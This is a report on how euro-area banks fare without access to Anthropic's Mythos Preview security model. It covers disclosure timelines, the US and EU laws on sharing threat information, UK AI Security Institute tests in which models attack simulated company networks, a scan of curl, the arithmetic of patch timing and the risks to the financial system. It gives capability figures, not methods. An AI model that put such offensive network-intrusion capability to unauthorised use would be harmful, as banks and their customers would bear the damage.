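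Lydia Zhang, president of the security company Ridge Security Technology, told Security Boulevard that the phrase "at its own discretion" created a major grey area, because no law or industry convention defined what that discretion should be based on. This is overstated, since disclosure conventions do cover when a partner should inform a software maintainer. But they don't cover whether a bank in New York should warn a competitor in Frankfurt, and a partner is free to share nothing.

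The Next Web argued that the new rules were widening the gap between partners and everyone else, because partners still saw the findings first. This overstates the problem, since a bank that receives a warning, even a late one, is better off than one that receives none. But even though partners may now share findings, outsiders still learn only what a partner chooses to tell them.

### Waiting for the maintainer

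Much of the delay for software that many banks share comes from repairing it. Researchers usually publish a flaw's details within 90 days of discovering it, but if a patch appears sooner, they publish around 45 days after the patch. In the example, they would publish around 18 June if a patch appeared on 4 May, or on 19 July if the maintainers never produced one. Anthropic cited this convention as its reason for not describing its partners' findings in full in May.

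The two-week average for a patch is probably too optimistic, because it presumably leaves out flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). It knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about one in eight. The figures cover flaws of every severity, found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and some of the reports were only days old. Even so, Anthropic and the maintainers knew of thousands of flaws that had no known patch.

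Other organisations can learn very little about those flaws. Until the disclosure period ends, the dashboard shows at most some dates, a status, severity ratings and a string of characters that lets people check the details later. Neither a euro-area bank nor a US bank can tell from such an entry whether it uses the affected software, but a US bank with Mythos Preview can scan the open-source components it uses and may find the same flaw itself. Access therefore gives some advantage even when both banks use the same software, and the advantage lasts longer when maintainers are slow.

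The advantage of knowing about a flaw early largely disappears once its details are public. By November the published entries included flaws in the web server nginx, the database PostgreSQL and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. Banks commonly use all three, and any bank can install the patches.

Anthropic intends to shorten the wait before it discloses flaws publicly. For flaws it reports from January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or the release of a patch if that comes first. Maintainers who are making progress can get two more weeks. Anthropic would generally hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch, to give users time to install it.

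The shorter deadlines would let the Frankfurt bank protect itself sooner, but attackers would also learn about some flaws that still have no patch. The deadlines apply only to flaws that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software or, with permission, in other companies' software. A partner bank that finds a flaw can follow a different timetable.

Faster sharing would also give the recipients more to check. Jacob Warner, IT director at the security company Xcape, told Security Boulevard that the change in Anthropic's rules could bring more complex reports than human teams could sort through by hand. Judging by Anthropic's figures, the number of reports seems to be a bigger problem than their accuracy. By November, the models had produced nearly 38,000 findings. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those.

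### Why a bank might keep quiet

If a bank describes an unrepaired flaw in its payment program, everyone who hears the description could use it to attack the bank. Repairing the flaw first removes most of that danger and need not delay a warning by much, since US banks were fixing some flaws within days. But describing even a repaired flaw reveals something about how the bank builds its systems, and could lead customers to ask how long the flaw had been there. Someone also has to write the warning, probably one of the specialists busy with repairs.

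A bank that is willing to share its findings may not know whom to tell. Zhang asked how outsiders could know which organisations had the same vulnerabilities. A bank in New York doesn't know what software a bank in Frankfurt runs, and the Frankfurt bank would be unlikely to publish a list of its software because attackers could use it too.

An industry body can get round this by sending a warning to all its members and letting each one check its own systems. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit with members in the United States and Europe, does this for finance. Members can label a warning to limit who may receive it. Such warnings are suitable for the library flaw once a patch exists, and for general lessons at any time. They are a poor way to share an unpatched flaw, because one careless recipient among thousands could leak it. It is unclear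 whether the large US banks used FS-ISAC to inform the smaller ones about Mythos.

### Legal protection for sharing

US banks might also fear lawsuits or accusations of colluding with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other for security purposes without breaking antitrust law, provided they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat (U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*). It also protects them from liability for sharing, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains.

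All three findings in the example appear to qualify as threat indicators. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) includes both security vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them in that category. Its definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include faulty procedures as well as faulty software, so it should also cover the password chain.

The law also seems to protect a US bank that warns a private bank in the euro area. The U.S. Code (2023) defines "private entity" to include any corporation, and the definition excludes foreign powers but not foreign companies. The protection is less certain if a foreign government controls the bank being warned. An American law cannot protect the US bank from claims under European law.

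Other provisions limit how much the law can help the Frankfurt bank. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves contracts in force, so the law would not have freed a partner from Glasswing's confidentiality terms, and it does not override a supplier's ban on revealing flaws in its product. The law neither requires companies to share nor makes them liable if they don't. Warning one firm does not oblige a company to warn another, so the New York bank could brief every small bank in the United States without briefing the Frankfurt bank.

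The law's future is uncertain. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, with lapses in between. An extension in February 2026 kept it in force until 30 September, so US banks had its protection when they shared information in May (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A later extension runs only until 11 December. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to extend the law for ten years, arguing that AI had made fast sharing more urgent (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long extension to limit the government's contacts with social media companies.

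It is unclear how much the uncertainty matters in practice. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might be less willing to share without the law. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information on threats, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He added in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. If he is right, the uncertainty would be a bigger obstacle to a new arrangement between US and euro-area banks than to existing ones among US banks.

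In the EU, Article 45 of DORA also lets financial firms share information about cyber threats, including alerts, attackers' techniques and configuration tools. They must share it within trusted groups, under arrangements that protect confidential information and respect data protection and competition rules. They must also notify their supervisors when they join such an arrangement. Like the American law, Article 45 permits sharing without requiring it, so it gives euro-area banks no right to warnings from US banks.

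### Which knowledge travels

Methods are easier to share than vulnerabilities because they reveal little about anyone's systems. In May, Anthropic offered the tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview to qualifying customers' security teams on request. One tool maps a company's code, has several copies of a model search it, sorts the results and writes reports. Another identifies the parts of the code an attacker would most likely target. Cisco published a specification that helps others build a system like its own.

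These tools work with models on general sale. They could spare a euro-area bank much of the preparation that CrowdStrike's team had to do before looking for flaws, but the search would still be limited by the model the bank could buy.

Lessons about workload are also easy to share. A bank that learns how many minor flaws its US counterparts found, and how fast they had to fix them, can move staff to patching, plan for more downtime and replace unsupported software sooner. It does not need details of any particular vulnerability to do this, so a US bank could explain these lessons to competitors without putting itself at risk.

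One bank's specific findings are of much use to another only if both run the same software, and they can usually be shared only after a patch exists. For that software, sharing can largely replace access, although a bank with the model may be able to protect itself earlier. For a bank's own code and configuration, other banks' experience can suggest where to look, but someone still has to examine that bank's systems.

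Shared information also goes out of date as banks change their software and more capable models appear. One of Reuters' sources expected US banks to test continually with Mythos and other AI products. A single briefing could give euro-area banks the early lessons, but to keep up they would need US banks to keep sharing findings as long as the testing continues.

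## How much does lack of access weaken a bank's defences?

A euro-area bank cannot learn about most of the flaws in its own code and network from US banks' findings. The harm from not running Mythos Preview itself depends on how many of those flaws it could find with other tools and how fast it repairs the ones it finds.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The clearest evidence that Mythos Preview was better than other tools comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

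Each of those exercises tests a single skill, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to fully controlling it, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, averaged 16. According to the ESRB, models released at the end of 2025 completed only 34% of the steps on average, or about 11.

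The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no staff watching for intruders and lacked security tools that companies often have. The model also started with access to the network and was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so the result is not good evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

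These limits make the simulation a less reliable guide to the damage a criminal would do with the model than to the model's value for defence. A criminal has to avoid the bank's alarms, but a bank testing its own network can tell its security staff to let the model continue.

Six extra steps may also matter less to a defender than to an attacker. An attacker has to complete the route to take over the network, but a bank that tests its defences with a weaker model and gets only halfway has still found several flaws, and repairing one of them may block the route. The bank would still not know about the flaws further along, which an intruder could reach another way.

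A newer version of Mythos Preview did better when the institute tested it in mid-May, taking over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completing Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It is unclear whether the US banks were using that version.

### One new flaw in curl

The case of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, suggests a much smaller advantage. Phones, cars, servers and many banks' systems contain curl. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed up for access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never received it. Someone who had the model offered to scan the code for him instead, and he received the report on 6 May.

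Mythos analysed 178,000 lines of curl's code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that curl's security team spent several hours checking them and agreed with only one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was a bug with no effect on security.

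Other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

Stenberg acknowledged that the earlier tools had an advantage because they came first and could find the easier bugs, so the comparison does not show that Mythos Preview was worse. In one scan, the model added little to a project that had already used several AI tools.

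By contrast, Mythos Preview found far more flaws in Firefox, another heavily tested program, than an older Anthropic model had. Effort may explain some of the difference, since Mozilla tested the model directly, while curl's developers received the results of a single scan. Firefox is also a far larger program than curl.

The scan of curl did not find every vulnerability. In late May Stenberg expected curl's published vulnerabilities for the year to reach 30 before the end of June. He reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had confirmed 81 by November. Some of the later ones may be in code written after the scan, but curl is a mature program, so many were probably already there in May.

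In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects reported another 45 vulnerabilities in curl. curl's team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Anthropic does not say which model the service uses, so this result can't be counted as a second test of Mythos Preview. It suggests that an AI scan can still find real mistakes in code that other AI tools have already searched.

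A bank's own software is likely to be in a worse state than curl. Automated tools have tested curl with random input for years, and specialists have carried out several paid audits. Its developers have written and rewritten each line of the current code about four times on average, and anyone can read the code and report a flaw. A bank's program for approving transfers, by contrast, may be decades old, and perhaps only a few employees have ever read it closely. Mythos Preview would probably find much more in such a program than it found in curl.

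But other AI tools would also find much more in code that AI has never searched. Stenberg wrote that any project that had never used such tools would probably discover a huge number of flaws: "Mythos will, and so will many of the others." If he is right, a euro-area bank that has not yet searched its code with AI could get much of the benefit from a model it can already buy, and it would be a mistake to wait for Mythos before starting.

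But his evidence covers only source code. In the earlier invented example, an intruder reached a bank's account records because of a stored password and badly separated machines. Scanning a single program would not reveal that route. The UK tests are closer to this problem, and Mythos Preview clearly outperformed Opus 4.6 in them.

### What euro-area banks could use instead

At least one large euro-area bank, Spain's BBVA, had a strong alternative to Mythos by mid-May. OpenAI released its general model GPT-5.5 in April and began a limited preview of a security version on 7 May, as it announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). On 12 May, Sandle's *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience* reported that OpenAI was giving its latest models, including the security version, to Deutsche Telekom, BBVA and dozens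 of other European companies. BBVA therefore had a better choice of tools than most banks when Elderson told them on 13 May to use the AI tools they had.

Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue* suggests that European institutions could now protect themselves as well with GPT-5.5 as with Mythos. It quotes the AI Security Institute as saying that GPT-5.5 "may be the strongest model we have tested". The suggestion was reasonable given the tests at the time, but the newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 in the institute's next round, according to Shah.

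Anthropic's and OpenAI's models performed similarly in the tests, and the lead switched from one to the other within weeks. A bank with OpenAI's model was probably at a small disadvantage to a US bank with Mythos Preview, and well ahead of a bank with neither. This inference rests on simulated attacks, because it is unclear what BBVA found with OpenAI's model or how many other euro-area banks received it.

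Anthropic's Claude Security scans, available from August, offered most of what a bank needs to check a program it wrote itself, but they didn't include a test attack on its network. They came four months after the first US banks got Mythos Preview, so they could shorten euro-area banks' delay but not eliminate it.

Mistral had even less to offer banks in the spring, because it was still developing its counterpart to Mythos.

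Chinese models caught up faster. By the end of June, security researchers considered Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 on par with Mythos in some bug-finding tasks, though it trailed American models in other areas. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 in some tests by the security company Semgrep.

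*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, an ECB analysis from November, supports part of this. Wendelborn and colleagues (2026) compared models using test results they collected on 11 November. They found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler security tests within four months of its April release, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Only the most advanced models could do the harder tests. American models generally led, Chinese ones tended to catch up within months, and European ones improved more slowly.

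By late 2026, a bank without Mythos could probably find simple flaws about as well as a bank that had used it in April. It was still at a disadvantage with difficult flaws unless it had one of the best American models. The US banks had also been able to make repairs for several months, and some had probably moved on to newer models.

Many of the Chinese models are cheap, and users can often download and modify them. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't have to send source code to a foreign company, and a foreign government can't switch the model off. The bank would need suitable computers, and it might reasonably distrust repairs suggested by a model it had not built. The Chinese models narrow the access gap, but attackers can download them too, which makes the bank's unrepaired flaws more dangerous.

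### Patches that arrive faster than banks install them

Slow patching leaves a bank open to attack even if it has the best model available, because attackers with such a model could turn a patch into an exploit within hours. Suppose a software company publishes a patch on 3 June and a bank installs it with its routine updates on 30 June, 27 days later. An attacker who needs two weeks to build an exploit from the patch would have 13 days to use it against the bank, while one who needs 12 hours would have 26 and a half days.

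The average time at risk depends on how often the bank installs patches. If patches are equally likely to appear at any point in a cycle of T days, and an exploit takes e days to build, the average is (T − e)² ÷ (2T) days when e is shorter than T. If the exploit takes longer than the cycle, the bank always installs the patch first.

| How often the bank installs patches | Average time at risk if an exploit takes two weeks | Average time at risk if an exploit takes 12 hours |
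|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 4.3 days | 14.5 days |
| Every 7 days | None | 3.0 days |
| Every day | None | 3 hours |

Faster exploits more than triple the time at risk for a bank that patches monthly, to 14.5 days. Patching weekly would cut this by about four-fifths, and the bank doesn't need Mythos for that. A US bank that has Mythos but patches monthly is at risk for just as long, unless it found the flaw earlier and put a temporary block in place.

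The calculation leaves out some things that help banks. They usually install the most urgent patches outside the normal cycle, so the monthly figures apply mainly to flaws that look minor. An attacker with an exploit must also choose this bank and reach the affected machine. But even daily patching may be too slow. The ESRB warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which an attacker can build an exploit before a bank can test and install the patch. The bank then has to rely on its other defences, such as barriers inside its network.

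Slow repairs also reduce what a bank gains from finding more flaws. For example, a bank that can repair 50 flaws a month would need four months to fix 200 flaws found with ordinary AI tools, or ten months to fix 500 found with Mythos. In the first four months it would repair the same number either way, though Mythos may still help it choose which to repair first. Doubling the number of repairs it could make would benefit the bank whichever tool it used.

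Elderson said supervisors had been raising a range of cybersecurity issues with banks for years, and that these were "all still valid" but banks now had to deal with them faster. In AskFuzz's *ECB summons banks over AI cybersecurity risks*, which draws on his Financial Times interview, he compares the change to moving from andante to presto, the musical terms for a walking pace and a very fast one.

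Lack of access may have contributed to the slowness, though. According to CPO Magazine, De Guindos thought banks were unprepared partly because they did not know what the new models could do. A manager who has seen a model break into the bank's own test network is more likely to approve extra downtime for repairs than one who has only read about it. A good briefing from a US bank could partly make up for this, since managers would need only a convincing account of what happened there.

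### What a test would cost, and who would check the results

A large euro-area bank could have afforded to use Mythos Preview. The UK institute let each model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated network. Suppose a bank used the same amount to test a copy of its own network, with 90 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. Each attempt would cost $3,500, made up of $2,250 for input at $25 per million tokens and $1,250 for output at $125 per million. Ten attempts would cost $35,000.

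A real bank's network is much bigger than the simulation, and the bank would also want to scan its code. It would have reason to spend more on each attempt too, because the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the 100-million-token limit and expected further improvement beyond it. Even if the full bill were 20 times as high, it would be $700,000. BNP Paribas could easily afford that, but a small savings bank might have to give up other security work to pay for it. At the lower price of Mythos 5.2, the same ten attempts would cost $11,200.

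Checking the results could cost more than producing them. If a specialist needs two hours to check each finding, 500 findings would take 1,000 hours, or more than six months of one person's work. Repairs would take additional time. Stenberg's experience suggests that such work can quickly overwhelm a small team. In late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and he was spending almost all his working time on them.

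Small banks are at a particular disadvantage because some costs do not shrink with the size of the bank. The ESRB's examples are licences for security tools, staff and dealings with regulators. Small banks also have more trouble finding specialists. And if a supplier wrote most of a bank's software, the bank may not have the source code to scan or the right to change it. Giving such a bank its own access to Mythos would do little unless someone else helped with the work.

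The ESRB suggests financial firms could extend existing joint initiatives to include the new models. For example, if ten savings banks used the same payment program, they could pay for one scan and share a team to check the results. Each bank would still need to examine its own network, but this would be less work overall than ten full tests. Their common supplier might be better placed than any of the banks to run the scan and fix any flaws.

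### Effects across the financial system

In June, the ESRB's board raised its rating of the risk of a cyberattack that disrupts the whole financial system from "elevated" to "severe", according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). In its formal warning, published on 7 July, the ESRB gives unequal access between countries as one reason for concern. It also says that attackers will benefit from the new models sooner than defenders, and that poorly equipped institutions may endanger better-equipped ones because the financial system depends on its weakest members.

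The ESRB called for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new models. It objected to arrangements that would help only certain kinds of institution or selected countries, because these could divide the EU's single market in finance. By that standard, giving Mythos to a few of the largest euro-area banks would not be enough, although those banks were best able to use it.

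Wider access would not remove the danger either, because banks would still have to test changes and wait for suppliers. For these reasons, the ESRB expects the defensive benefits to appear gradually over the next few years. Its warning does not estimate how much of the danger comes from unequal access, but judging by its argument, slow repairs and shared suppliers seem at least as important.

The ESRB's longer analysis includes an invented scenario in which criminals obtain such models while no institution in the EU has authorised access to them. The criminals mainly attack smaller banks, other financial firms and companies that hold cryptocurrency. Most banks suffer only minor losses, but one fails and authorities have to step in, and several cryptocurrency firms suffer catastrophic damage. The analysis also describes more serious scenarios in which disruption spreads through the whole system.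 The ESRB stresses that its scenarios do not imply any particular likelihood.

One way that could happen is through trouble at a shared supplier. Wendelborn and colleagues warn that an incident at a technology company could spread to banks through disrupted operations, financial links and a loss of confidence, EconoTimes reports. They found that even banks with strong security face risks from unequal access to models and dependence on a few suppliers. If a cloud company fails, its customers lose service whether or not they have Mythos. For this kind of risk, Microsoft and Amazon having the model in April mattered more than BNP Paribas not having it.

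The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes banks as well placed to absorb shocks because they have plenty of capital and cash and make good profits. These resources would help a bank pay for repairs and survive losses from theft, but they would not restart a payment system, as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China found in 2023.

Records of past attacks do not show how much harm the access gap has done. The ECB analysis used a database of publicly reported attacks that had a political dimension or involved critical infrastructure. The database leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money, which are an important threat to banks. It also began to include more kinds of attack in February 2023, which may explain part of the later increase in recorded attacks, and recent attacks can take time to appear. It therefore cannot be used to tell whether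 criminals attacked banks that lacked Mythos more often, or whether they got in through flaws the model would have found.
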